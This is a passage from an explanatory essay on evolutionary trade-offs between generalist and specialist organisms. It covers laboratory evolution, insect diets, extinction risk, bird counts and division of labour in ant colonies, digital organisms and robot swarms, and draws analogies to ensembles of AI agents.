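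They judged the generalists as Levins would have done, by whether each fell below or above the straight line between the two extreme specialists (zero and 80%). In salt, 55% of the generalist lineages were clearly below the line, 29% were too close to the line to tell and 16% were clearly above. In copper the shares were 52%, 39% and 9%. (The paper prints 82% for the first copper figure, but its count of 46 out of 88 is 52%.) Breadth therefore usually hurt performance, but a minority of lineages were exceptions, and some of those beat the specialists in the specialists' own environments.

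The copper results also suggest that a generalist can fall behind without a trade-off. Yeast that specialised in copper-free food or in high copper rarely got worse in the other condition, yet the generalists still fell short on average. Fasanello and colleagues think the generalists may have been adapting more slowly, the disadvantage that Whitlock and others had predicted.

In the bacterium *E. coli*, generalists fell behind specialists late in an evolution experiment. Slow adaptation alone would produce the opposite pattern, with generalists eventually catching up. Satterwhite and Cooper (2015), in *Constraints on adaptation of Escherichia coli to mixed-resource environments increase over time*, let populations evolve for 6,000 generations on one food or on two together. For the first 4,000 generations, most generalist populations improved on each food as fast as the specialists did. From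 generation 5,000 onwards, every generalist population had fallen behind the specialists. An experiment that stopped at generation 4,000 would have shown no disadvantage for most of the generalists.

This pattern is fairly general. Visher and Boots cite a 2017 paper in which Bono, Smith, Pfennig and Burch analysed published experiments and found trade-offs more often in the longer ones. Trade-offs were also more common after evolution in constant conditions than in varied ones. Among the varied conditions, they were more common when conditions differed from place to place than when they changed over time. A population that has to reproduce in both conditions often seems to acquire mutations that help in both, at least at first.

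A possible explanation is that trade-offs arise only near a performance limit. Someone who has never exercised can get better at both running and weightlifting, but a champion runner who puts on muscle will probably slow down. Biologists call the limit a Pareto front, the set of types that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. An organism new to the laboratory may be far from this limit, in which case it can improve in several respects at once.

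Visher and Boots support this idea with a yeast experiment by Li and colleagues. Yeast in a flask first ferments glucose, then lives on the alcohol by respiration, and finally starves. Moving the cells to fresh food every one, two or five days changes how long each phase lasts and therefore which abilities matter. The team collected about 500 improved types that evolved under such schedules, most with a single helpful mutation. Some were better than the original yeast in all three phases, so the original was still short of the limit. But none combined the best fermentation with the best respiration, or the best respiration with the best performance during starvation. Such a type would have spread very fast, and the team calculated that they would have had at least an 84% chance of detecting it even if only one specific single-letter change in the DNA could produce it. The limits for both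 pairs of abilities bulged outwards, so the trade-offs were weak and a compromise type could still win under a suitable schedule.

Generalists may fall behind because further improvements in breadth are hard to find, even if better generalists are physically possible. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast reveals a shift from pleiotropic to modular adaptation* (2024) describes yeast that evolved in two steps. The first helpful mutations improved both fermentation and respiration. The second ones tended to improve only respiration, and often made fermentation worse. The paper's analysis rejects the explanation that the yeast could not ferment any faster. Perhaps few mutations can improve both abilities, and the yeast had already acquired the easy ones.

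In other cases the trade-off is strong enough to prevent generalists from evolving. *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization and Phenotypic Diversification* (2022) describes microbes that evolved on fructose, on galactose or on a mixture. On galactose, some populations at first improved without getting worse on fructose, but later improvements always came with a loss. The mixture produced fructose specialists and galactose specialists but no generalist. Trade-offs can also occur within what looks like a single condition. *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase* (Tarkington, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) found them between the early and late parts of the period after food runs out. The number of trade-offs an experiment finds therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divide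 the conditions.

### Abilities lost through disuse

Kawecki argued that a specialist may also lose its other abilities just because it doesn't use them. The longest test is Richard Lenski's experiment, in which 12 populations of *E. coli* have lived on glucose since 1988. It has no generalist populations, so it can't measure how much breadth handicaps a generalist, but it does show how specialists lose their other abilities.

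After 20,000 generations, the bacteria competed about 70% better on glucose than their ancestor did, but they had become worse on several other foods. Researchers first attributed these losses to a trade-off. Vaughn Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, recalls that separate populations had suffered similar losses, which would be unlikely if the damage were random. The losses also came early, while the bacteria were adapting to glucose. Some populations had also developed much higher mutation rates, up to about 100 times normal. Random damage should have made these populations lose far more than the others, but at that point it had not.

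Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, tested the populations again with a different measure of growth and a wider range of foods. By generation 50,000, the populations with high mutation rates did clearly worse on foods other than glucose. Leiby and Marx concluded that most of the specialisation came from mutations that made no difference on glucose and had accumulated because nothing removed them. They also found that adapting to glucose could bring general improvements on other foods.

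Whether a population can keep its breadth depends on the mechanism. If the mutations that help on glucose also impair growth on other foods, a population can't be at its best on both. If the other abilities decay through disuse, occasional growth on other foods might preserve them with little loss of growth on glucose. Both mechanisms can operate in the same organism. Visher and Boots note that, among the viruses from human and dog cells, specialists on one cell type had lost fitness on the other through a trade-off, while specialists on the second had lost fitness on the first through accumulated mutations.

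### Trade-offs in plant-eating insects

Many classic arguments about specialisation concern insects, which often eat only one plant or a few related ones. A trade-off would explain this narrow diet if being better at digesting one plant made a caterpillar worse at digesting another. Biologists test for this by taking siblings from many families and raising some on one plant and some on another. If there is a trade-off, the families that do best on one plant should do badly on the other.

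Experiments seldom find that insects which do well on one plant do worse on another. Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012) reviewed two decades of research in *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions*, and report that the correlation between an insect family's performance on different plants is nearly always positive or close to zero. They concluded that simple genetic trade-offs in performance are "either rare or difficult to detect". Writers on AI cite the review for the disadvantages of generalism, but most of the research it covers did not find the most direct kind, a trade-off in performance.

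Breadth may have disadvantages that are difficult to detect. Some families are healthier than others and do well everywhere, which can hide a trade-off involving only a few genes. Most of the studies used weak designs, and many measured only young insects. In one leaf-mining fly, the adults' choice of plant made sense only when researchers counted how many eggs the adults could lay. Laboratory conditions can also hide disadvantages. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, describes a plant bacterium that becomes resistant to a virus by losing the hair-like structures that the virus attaches to. This does the bacterium no harm in a flask, but in nature it needs those structures to cling to leaves. Dennehy also reports that experiments on viruses of bacteria have often found a disadvantage to infecting many hosts, and that it was usually larger where food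 was poor. Most laboratory populations live on rich food, which may make the disadvantage harder to see.

Forister and colleagues discuss several ways in which insects could become specialists without any such trade-off. In one, which also occurs in Draghi's later simulations, a population gets better at using whatever is more common and then starts to refuse the rest. Insects could also become specialists when some of their genes stop working. One fruit fly that specialises on a single host has lost some of its bitter taste receptors, which may have kept its ancestors away from that host.

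Another explanation is that insects have small brains and limited attention, and those that look for many kinds of plant have more signals to sort through. In experiments with aphids, specialists decided faster than generalists whether to accept a plant, and studies of other insects found that specialists chose better places to lay their eggs. A test that puts larvae directly on a leaf will not measure this disadvantage of breadth, because it affects how insects find and choose food.

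Predators can matter as much as food in determining which plants suit an insect. One butterfly does best on plants where ants are tending other insects, because the ants keep predators away. In *Timema* stick insects, predators that hunt by sight favour specialising on one plant, and the effect is stronger when combined with differences in food quality. An insect could therefore grow equally well on two plants in a cage and still survive better in the wild by keeping to one.

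## Do generalist species survive change better?

Researchers choose the conditions in laboratory experiments, which seldom last long enough for a species to die out. Wild populations and fossils show which species survived when a climate shifted or a habitat disappeared. But many things changed at once, so it is hard to tell whether a species survived because it was a generalist or because of another trait that generalists often have, such as being common.

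*Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) compares three kinds of study. Ecologists count living species over years or decades. Palaeontologists measure how long fossil species and larger groups lasted, and which survived mass extinctions. Evolutionary biologists draw family trees of living species and infer whether their ancestors were specialists.

Ecologists mostly find that specialist species fare worse than generalists. Birds, bats, bumblebees and plants that need a particular habitat have tended to decline more than those that use several. The evidence on diet is more mixed. Specialists were at greater risk in 13 of 15 cases involving insects and the plants they feed on or pollinate, but a narrow diet made no difference to the bats or the bumblebees.

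The fossil record also suggests that generalists survive better, but the evidence is weaker. Specialists lasted for less time than generalists in 10 of 16 studies and survived major extinctions less well in four of six. For example, omnivorous sea urchins survived the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous better than plant-eating ones. A narrow diet shortened survival in eight of 10 studies, but a narrow habitat did so in only four of eight.

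Evolutionary family trees, however, mostly don't show that specialisation is a dead end. If it were, specialists would appear only on the youngest branches, because older ones would have died out, and they would never give rise to generalists. In about 80% of the studies, specialists either turned back into generalists or survived as specialists. Nymphalini butterflies began as specialists and later produced generalists. The plant *Dalechampia* relied on resin-collecting pollinators in mainland Africa, but after it reached Madagascar, where there were none, it came to use a wider range of insects. *Dendroctonus* bark beetles do fit the first prediction, as the species that feed on a single genus of tree are all recent.

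### Why the three kinds of study disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. A bird seen only five times can't have been recorded in more than five habitats, so rare species look like specialists even when they aren't. Rare species are also more likely to die out, which makes specialisation look linked to decline even where it may not be. Palaeontologists often have to infer diet from the shape of a fossil, and studies that do this more often find specialists at risk than studies with direct evidence of how the animal lived. Studies based on evolutionary family trees probably have the opposite bias, because most of them sort species into just two classes, which makes a return from specialist to generalist look easier than it is.

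Colles and colleagues then counted only the few studies free of the biases they had identified. Specialists declined in 73% of the ecological studies, 45% of the fossil studies and 43% of the family-tree studies. Their recent decline therefore looks real, but their long-term disadvantage is much less certain. Generalists also tend to have larger geographic ranges, and a large range alone protects a species because a local disaster leaves survivors elsewhere. Once range is taken into account, niche breadth may have no effect on how long a fossil group lasts.

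The rest of the disagreement may be real. An ecologist counts a vanished population as a loss, but a lineage can lose many species and still flourish if it produces new ones fast enough. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba argued in the 1980s that specialist lineages do this. A drying climate breaks a forest into patches, and the forest specialists in each patch die out or evolve separately into new species. A generalist can live in the land between the patches, so its populations stay connected and it splits less often. Large mammals with relatively specialised diets have indeed formed new species faster.

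Specialists also differ in how easily they can change. Some can't switch foods because their bodies can't handle any others. Others could eat several foods but have enough time to search for the best one, and these can switch when it disappears. Colles and colleagues suggest that many of the insects in the family-tree studies are of the second kind, whereas palaeontologists, who work from jaws and filters, mostly identify the first kind.

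### Are generalists replacing specialists?

Clavel, Julliard and Devictor argued in *Worldwide decline of specialist species* that generalists are replacing specialists in many places, as niche theory predicts for disturbed habitats. They warned of functional homogenisation, in which the species in a community fill a narrower range of roles. This is part of biotic homogenisation, the broader process by which the wildlife of different places becomes more alike.

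British bird counts seem to support this. The table uses official statistics from Defra, the UK environment department (*Wild bird populations in the UK and England, 1970 to 2024*, 2025).

| UK breeding birds | Number of species | Change since 1970 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland specialists | 12 | −75% | −13% |
| Farmland generalists | 7 | −24% | −7% |
| Woodland specialists | 25 | −44% | −2% |
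| Woodland generalists | 12 | −4% | −6% |

Over half a century, the specialists did far worse than the generalists in both habitats, but in woodland the generalists have done slightly worse since 2019. Some species also differ sharply from the rest of their group. The greenfinch, a farmland generalist, has declined by 66%, largely because of a disease, while two farmland specialists, the stock dove and the goldfinch, have more than doubled in number.

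The average specialisation of a community can fall without any loss of specialists. *Changing densities of generalist species underlie apparent homogenization of UK bird communities* (Sullivan, Newson and Pearce-Higgins, 2016) ranked 195 bird species by how evenly each was spread over 12 habitats, and split them into four groups. Between 1994 and 2012, the most generalist group gained about 132 birds per square kilometre and the moderate generalists lost about 21. Neither group of specialists changed by as much as one bird per square kilometre, and the most specialised group rose slightly.

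These results seem to conflict with Defra's partly because the two sources classify some of the same birds differently. Sullivan and colleagues count the lapwing, yellowhammer and grey partridge as moderate generalists because they use several kinds of open country. Defra counts all three as farmland specialists, along with the goldfinch, which Sullivan and colleagues place among the most widespread generalists. The dates also matter, because farmland birds declined fastest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before the second survey began. When Sullivan and colleagues sorted the birds by four broad habitats instead of 12, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one, and the most specialised group now declined.

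Specialist butterflies have also generally fared worse than adaptable species over 50 years of counts, according to UKCEH (2026), a British ecological research centre. The pearl-bordered fritillary, whose caterpillars eat almost nothing but violets, is down 70%. But the small tortoiseshell, a garden generalist, is down 87%, and the black hairstreak, a specialist that conservationists have helped, has increased more than ninefold since 1995. In the tropics, *Little long-term change in regional species richness of tropical butterflies* reports that between 1857 and 2022, species that feed on many plants became more common and forest species held steady or declined, with no lasting fall in the total number of species.

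Generalists can survive change better than specialists without outcompeting them. A few adaptable birds dominate Beijing's parks, but *Urban Parks Act as Refuges for Avian Biodiversity in Chaoyang District, Beijing* attributes the shortage of specialists there more to unsuitable habitat than to competition. If someone drains a marsh, its specialists disappear whether or not a generalist moves in. A species can also become more of a generalist because it is doing well. According to *When species become generalists*, 34 bird species spread into more habitats in years when they were numerous, and only one became more specialised. Presumably the best habitat fills up and the surplus birds go elsewhere.

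Human pressure doesn't always make places more alike. Le Tortorec, Häkkilä and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing human environmental footprint does not lead to biotic homogenization*, used counts of 162 bird species at 2,217 forested points in Minnesota. They grouped the points into 287 areas and calculated how much of each area's diversity came from differences between its points:

β = (γ − α) / γ

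Here γ is the diversity of the whole area and α is the average diversity at one point. Homogenisation would lower β, but neither forest loss nor a heavier human footprint (more people, roads, farmland and power lines) lowered it. The β for diversity in what the birds eat and how they feed was about 20% higher at the most heavily used end of the range than at the least used end.

A rise in β isn't always good news. Suppose an area has a diversity (γ) of 20 and its points average 12 (α), so that β is 40%. If each point then loses two species but none disappears from the whole area, α falls to 10, γ stays at 20 and β rises to 50%. The points have become more distinct only because each has fewer species. Le Tortorec and colleagues think something like this may have happened. They also note that northern Minnesota is still mostly forest, that their sample left out the most heavily converted land,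 and that a century or more of logging may have made the forests alike before anyone counted the birds. Perhaps homogenisation sets in only under heavier pressure. They didn't compare generalists with specialists directly, so their result counts against a general law of homogenisation more than against the decline of specialists. Results also differ between kinds of organism. *Tropical Land‐Use Change Disrupts Zeta‐Diversity Across Taxa* found that, after land-use change in the tropics, bird communities were more alike but dung beetle communities were less alike.

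### Microbes that found new species

The most striking figure in favour of generalists comes from a study of microbes, *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* (2017). Sriswasdi, Yang and Iwasaki collected about 2.7 million fragments of a gene that all bacteria and archaea carry, from 61 environments such as soil, seawater and the human gut. They merged similar environments into 11 clusters and classed species found in one cluster as specialists and those found in five or more as generalists. This gave 9,464 specialists and 759 generalists.

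They then placed those they could match on an existing family tree and fitted a model with six rates: how fast generalists and specialists each split into new species, die out, and turn into the other type. Generalists formed new species 19 times as fast as specialists did, and faster than they died out, while specialists died out faster than they split. But generalists turned into specialists three times as often as the reverse, which helps explain why specialists are so much more numerous. On this account, a generalist spreads into new environments and its descendants adapt to each one, most of them becoming specialists in the process.

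The direction of the result held when Sriswasdi and colleagues changed the definition of a species and the way they identified generalists, but the ratio was nearer 10. The size of the ratio is also doubtful because the model assumes that the tree includes every surviving species. The team deleted a random fifth of the tree in each of 100 tests, which made little difference, but the missing species are unlikely to be a random sample. Specialists outnumber generalists by 12 to one in the survey, yet they make up only 43% of the tree. Leaving out mostly specialists makes their branches look longer and their speciation slower than they are. Daniel Rabosky and Emma Goldberg also showed in 2015 that models of this kind often indicate that a trait affects speciation when it doesn't.

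Even a sound figure for microbes might not apply to animals, since the mammals Vrba studied show the opposite pattern. Sriswasdi and colleagues suggest this is because animals that reproduce sexually keep exchanging genes as they move around, which makes a widespread generalist less likely to split into new species. Most bacteria reproduce by dividing, so gene exchange doesn't limit them in this way.

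### Surviving a shock and winning in steady conditions

A species that can use many resources will probably find some left after a disaster, but it may not do well once conditions settle, when specialists can use each resource more efficiently. The fossil counts don't separate these two cases well. Specialists fared worse in about the same share of studies of major extinctions as in studies of how long groups lasted. But the intervals between mass extinctions last millions of years and include plenty of climate change, so they are nothing like the constant environment in which Levins's specialists win.

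*Strange invaders increase disturbance and promote generalists in an evolving food web* (Morris, Allhoff and Valdovinos, 2021) describes a simulation of species that eat one another, in which those with narrow diets had a higher maximum rate of attack. Most new species were slight variants of residents, but about one in five was an invader, and the researchers varied how much the invaders differed from the residents. Stranger invaders caused larger swings in food supply and more extinctions, and specialists' lifespans shortened while those of generalists hardly changed. Disturbance gave generalists an advantage by removing their rivals, though beyond a certain point more disturbance added little to that advantage. Because the researchers built in the specialists' greater efficiency, the model doesn't show how common such a trade-off is in nature.

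Generalists that gain an advantage during a period of change may still keep it after the change ends. As Britain warmed, mobile butterflies that use many habitats spread north while specialists declined. Colles and colleagues suggest that by arriving first, the generalists may be able to hold their ground against specialists that come later.

### The human lineage

Humans are the only broadly intelligent species known to have spread over most of the world's land, harming many other species in the process by hunting them and transforming their habitats. Two accounts link this success to breadth.

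Rick Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed in the 1990s that unstable climates selected for flexibility. East Africa swung repeatedly between wet and dry, and the swings grew wider over the last few million years. He argued that no habitat lasted long enough for a lineage to benefit from adapting closely to it, so selection favoured bigger brains, versatile tools and wider social ties, which help in any habitat. This is Levins's case of conditions that change between generations. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, several large grazing species disappeared as the landscape became less stable. By about 320,000 years ago, the people there had replaced heavy handaxes with smaller, more varied tools, some made from stone carried over long distances.

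The timing fits, but it is weak evidence. The climate was nearly always swinging, so almost any innovation would fall near a swing. Competition within groups or a richer diet could also explain larger brains. Other human species lived through the same instability and died out, including *Homo erectus*, which ranged from Africa to Java and lasted more than a million and a half years. With only one surviving lineage, we can't tell how much flexibility contributed to its survival.

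Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart proposed the second account in 2018. They call *Homo sapiens* a "generalist specialist", a species that lives almost everywhere because its separate groups each specialise. Some 45,000 years ago, people in the Sri Lankan rainforest were hunting monkeys and squirrels, and others later learned to live in the Arctic and on the Tibetan plateau. This description of our species is well supported, but it is less secure as an explanation of why we outlasted our relatives, whose remains are scarce. Denisovans also lived on the Tibetan plateau, at least 160,000 years ago, so specialising in a harsh environment wasn't unique to *Homo sapiens*.

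Colles and colleagues describe the same arrangement in other species, where different individuals use different foods or habitats. Each individual gets the efficiency of a specialist, and the species can still fall back on another resource when one fails. They knew of no study that had directly tested whether such species last longer. Generalists also did no better than usual in the groups where the arrangement is most likely, such as plants and parasites.

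Human specialisation is unusual in that people learn most of it. A child can grow up to be a reindeer herder or a rainforest hunter, but an adult who has learned one way of life can't simply take up another. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people found enough to eat. The two men had gathered nardoo, a seed-like plant food that the Yandruwandha ate, but had not learned to prepare it properly.

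## When does dividing labour among specialists pay?

A leafcutter ant that only carried leaves would soon die on its own. In a colony, other workers tend the fungus that the ants eat, guard the nest and raise the young. Most workers have no offspring, so their genes spread mainly through the new queens and males that the colony produces. The ants in a colony, like the cells in a body, therefore succeed or fail together, whereas rival species gain at each other's expense.

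An ensemble of AI systems is more like a colony than a set of rival species if its owner keeps or drops it as a whole. In the earlier example, such a group could give every A task to an A-specialist and every B task to a B-specialist, so both would always score 1.0. The 0.7 generalist would then lose even though the trade-off is weak. Whether the group wins therefore depends on how reliably it matches its members to tasks and how many resources the matching uses.

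### Selection between groups

Selection produces a useful mix of specialists only if whole groups succeed or fail together. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, tested this with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The team divided the organisms into 400 groups and rewarded each organism for doing one of five logic tasks. The hardest task quadrupled an organism's speed, while the easiest tasks doubled it. Faster organisms make more copies, so selection within a group favoured the hardest task. At regular intervals the groups also competed, and those that performed the most kinds of task were copied.

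With both kinds of selection acting together, groups performed an average of 4.51 of the five tasks, compared with 0.77 when selection acted only within groups. Migration lowered the 4.51 average to 2.99 when 5% of offspring moved to another group, and to 2.05 when 20% did. Presumably migration let fast-copying organisms spread between groups without depending on any one group's success. *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms* reports a similar pattern in simulated microbes, where division of labour became less likely as group members became less closely related. By analogy, agents that belong to different firms and are paid separately may be harder to form into a good team than agents with one owner.

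A shared payoff doesn't guarantee that specialising is worthwhile. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, modelled groups of identical cells that can either reproduce or help others survive. They found three routes to specialisation:

- Returns accelerate, so that a cell which doubles its effort on one job more than doubles the result. This corresponds to a strong trade-off.
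- Some cells are better placed for one job from the start, for example because they have fewer neighbours.
- Specialists make each other more valuable. Extra help is worth most to a cell that puts everything into reproduction, provided that enough of the help reaches it.

The last route can work even with diminishing returns, but only under demanding conditions. If returns are linear, cells in a chain have to pass more than half of the benefit they produce to their neighbours. In a well-mixed group of ten, they have to pass on more than 90%. The cells also need a way to coordinate their roles. When Cooper and colleagues assigned roles at random, only accelerating returns could favour specialisation.

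### When switching tasks takes time

Even if specialists are no better at their jobs, they save the time that generalists lose switching between jobs. Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, simulated 1,000 colonies of 100 workers with two tasks. Undone work builds up, and a worker takes on a task when the backlog exceeds its inherited threshold, much as the flatmate least tolerant of dirty dishes ends up washing them. All workers started with the same thresholds. When switching took no time, the thresholds evolved to zero, so every worker was always willing to do either task and nobody specialised.

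The team then made workers wait before starting a different task. Specialisation evolved once the wait was at least two time steps, which was enough to cut an unspecialised colony's performance by 25% or more. After 40,000 generations with a two-step wait, 55.6% of colonies were highly specialised, meaning they scored above 0.5 on a scale where 0 is choosing tasks at random and 1 is never switching. No colony reached 1, because sexual reproduction kept mixing the thresholds and some workers inherited no preference. Whatever the wait, specialisation typically failed to evolve when colonies were heavily penalised for departing from an equal split of work between the tasks, because a colony of specialists could easily end up with too many of one kind.

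In *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, Duarte, Scholtens and Weissing (2012) replaced the thresholds with small neural networks. Again, no specialisation evolved when switching tasks carried no penalty. When there was a penalty, highly specialised colonies were about 20% fitter than unspecialised ones.

Digital organisms give a similar result with more tasks. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*, Goldsby (2011) gave groups of genetically identical programs nine logic tasks, each earning a different resource. A group could reproduce once it had collected enough resources in total. An organism lost 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles when it changed tasks. The table shows how much an observer could learn about an organism's task from knowing which organism it was. Zero means no division of labour.

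| Resources needed to reproduce | Free switching | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Division of labour increased with the switching cost in every row, though only slightly in the last, where groups divided the work even when switching was free. The world started with only 900 units, so a group that needed 1,000 had to wait for more to flow in and did best by collecting all nine resources at once. Speed can therefore be a reason to divide work even without switching costs.

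For the logic tasks, the organisms evolved to coordinate mostly by sending messages to their neighbours. In another experiment, with 25 simple roles, they mostly used their position. One successful program added its column number to five times its row number, which gave every place on a five-by-five grid a different role. When Goldsby disabled messaging in the groups that relied on it, or position sensing in the others, the typical group's division of labour fell to zero.

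Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, found that when switching tasks was heavily penalised, many organisms lost the ability to do tasks alone. According to a university press release, *Division of labor offers insight into the evolution of multicellular life (2012)*, these organisms solved complex tasks using the results of simpler tasks sent by their neighbours, and could no longer copy themselves alone. This dependence makes specialisation hard to reverse. Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, suggest that division of labour may be a "one-way street" because the more members depend on each other, the less likely they are to go back to working without it.

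### Robots on a slope

The surroundings can determine whether switching between tasks takes much time or effort. When leafcutter ants harvest trees, some often cut leaves and drop them to the ground while others carry them home. In species that live in grassland, each ant usually does the whole job. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, reproduced this difference with simulated teams of four robots that fetched objects from one end of an arena.

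In one version, the objects lay at the top of a slope. Robots climbed at a tenth of their normal speed, but objects dropped at the top slid down. The researchers first tried every mix of three ready-made strategies. On the slope, the best team had two robots that stayed at the top and dropped objects and two that collected them at the bottom, and it brought back 144 objects in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, the best team was four generalists, which brought back 120.

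Ferrante and colleagues then let the robots' behaviour evolve from simple actions such as moving towards a light, turning at random and picking something up. They rewarded each team only for the number of objects it brought home. In 13 of 22 runs on the slope, the robots evolved to deliver most objects by dividing the job. The other runs got stuck on poorer solutions. No run that had adopted a high degree of division later abandoned it. In the same experiment on flat ground, no team evolved to divide the job.

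Switching costs alone can't explain the result, because gravity also helped move the objects. But the result does show that specialists can share a design. All four robots in an evolved team ran the same program, and their roles depended on where they were and what they found. A robot on its way up collected any objects it came across at the bottom, and went on to the top if there were none. Like role-specialised agents, the robots could change jobs when the supply of objects changed.

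### Why many ants stay flexible

Most ants are flexible too. Workers usually change roles with age and with the needs of the colony, as *Endoreduplication underlies body size variation in monomorphic ants* notes. Specialists often do a job no better than other ants, which makes this flexibility less puzzling. Adam Smith gave three reasons why specialisation makes human industry more productive: practice improves skill, workers lose less time between tasks, and people invent machines for narrow jobs. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, tested the first of these on ants and found that specialists were no more efficient than other workers.

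Other social insects fit the same pattern. In *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, most workers of the common wasp collected several kinds of material over their lives, and those that kept to one were no better at it. *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* describes ants in which a few workers carried most of the young, but no faster than the others. Specialists are often more efficient in species whose workers have very different bodies, such as those with large-jawed soldiers. Where bodies are alike, specialising may help more by saving switching time than by improving skill, and *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* reports that ants lose time when they switch tasks.

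A colony of specialists may have the wrong workers when needs change. Ito and Higginson (2025), in *Specialism and generalism in social animals in variable environments*, modelled colonies with two tasks and workers of any degree of specialisation. In their main case, a specialist scores 1.0 on its own task and zero on the other, while a full generalist scores about 0.71 on each. Suppose a colony has 100 workers and more work than it can finish. If the tasks are equally urgent, 50 specialists of each kind complete 50 units of each task, while 100 generalists complete only 35 of each. If all the work is suddenly of one kind, half the specialists have nothing useful to do and the other half complete 50 units, whereas the generalists complete 71.

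In the model, specialists did best when there was a lot of work and the mix of tasks stayed steady. Generalists did best when the mix swung widely, or when there was so little work that they could finish it anyway. Between these cases, the best colony had partly specialised workers or a mixture of specialists and generalists. If returns to specialisation were linear or accelerating, full specialists always did best. Ito and Higginson assume that colonies assign their workers perfectly, which favours any arrangement that relies on assignment. They say field data to test the predictions are still lacking.

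Group size also matters. Taborsky and colleagues point out that chance changes in the workforce or workload disrupt small groups more than large ones, so members of small groups have to switch tasks more often. A colony with spare workers can keep its specialists and still cope with losses, as long as it has enough food for the idle workers. According to *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, idle ants took over when researchers removed active ones.

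### Tasks that can't be done in parallel

When switching costs little, a group can simply put several generalists to work side by side. Each fry cook in a burger bar can make whole meals without waiting for anyone else, but if there is only one grill, the cooks get in each other's way. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, argue that specialists should win where such bottlenecks limit parallel work. They adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a job runs when more processors share it. Their formula for the speed-up from adding one more generalist is

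S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₘ/sₘ)

where f is the share of the total time that each of the m steps takes, and s is the speed-up on that step. For N agents and a step that at most B agents can do at once,

s = min(N, B) / min(N − 1, B)

With two agents, s is 2 for a step that has room for both and 1 for a step that doesn't. Suppose cooking in a pot takes 40% of the time needed to make a soup. With only one pot, but room for both agents at every other step, S is 1 / (0.4/1 + 0.6/2), or about 1.43. A second pot would raise S to 2. The lower S is, the less a team gains from having two generalists, and the more likely it should be to specialise.

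Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two agents deliver soups together. The agents learned from scratch by trial and error. The main test used small kitchens of equal size, with one or two pots, various obstacles and three recipes. The agents ended up doing mostly different jobs in 81 teams and mostly the same jobs in 59. The correlation between S and the degree of specialisation was −0.667, so teams tended to specialise less where the formula predicted a larger gain from parallel work.

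This is good evidence about which arrangement agents learn, but weaker evidence about which is better, because the experiment didn't compare specialist teams with generalist ones. An earlier test on a more varied set of 3,200 kitchens gave a correlation of −0.486, and about three quarters of the teams specialised. Agents were more likely to specialise when there were more possible situations to learn about, even where two generalists should have been faster. A narrow job is easier to learn, so training may stop at a division of labour that isn't the best. The formula also leaves out switching costs, coordination costs and differences in skill.

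Breadth can also mean understanding what other members of the group are doing. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated groups of up to 16 agents working on 30 mathematical problems. They call agents that can interpret only a few of the others "specialists" and agents that can interpret many "generalists", whatever tasks the agents can do. Groups of generalists did better on problems that required finding new solutions, choosing among options or coordinating decisions. Groups of specialists linked by a few generalists did better when members had conflicting aims and needed to negotiate. Meluso and colleagues suggest that a group may settle too early on a poor compromise when all its members can interpret one another.

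The result also depended on how far each agent could search in one step. In groups of eight with a wide search range, agents that ignored one another scored 6.7% higher than agents that took account of everyone. With a very narrow range, they scored about 7% lower. Information about others helps an agent choose between small changes, but it also gives the agent more to consider, which can be too much when it is searching widely. These agents were simple optimising programs, so the percentages are weak evidence about teams of language models.

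### The cost of coordination

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits specialisation, because a village can't keep a full-time wigmaker busy. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs are often the tighter limit. Their example was that a large city has many doctors with the same specialty, who could divide their field further if the number of patients were the only constraint. In their model, splitting work among more people raises each person's output but also raises coordination costs, because workers may shirk or hold out for more pay, and messages may get lost. A team is the best size when one more specialist would add as much to coordination costs as to output. Ants and identical programs with a shared payoff have less reason to shirk, but they still have to get information to the members that need it.

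People sometimes divide work for reasons other than efficiency. Diehl and Preisendörfer (2025), in *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies*, argue that social norms and power also shape who does what. An office may therefore have many specialised jobs without needing them.

The effect of coordination cost is easy to calculate for the specialists in the earlier example, which score 1.0 on their own kind of task and 0.2 on the other. If a share r of tasks reaches the right specialist and coordination takes k off the average score, the group scores

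r × 1.0 + (1 − r) × 0.2 − k

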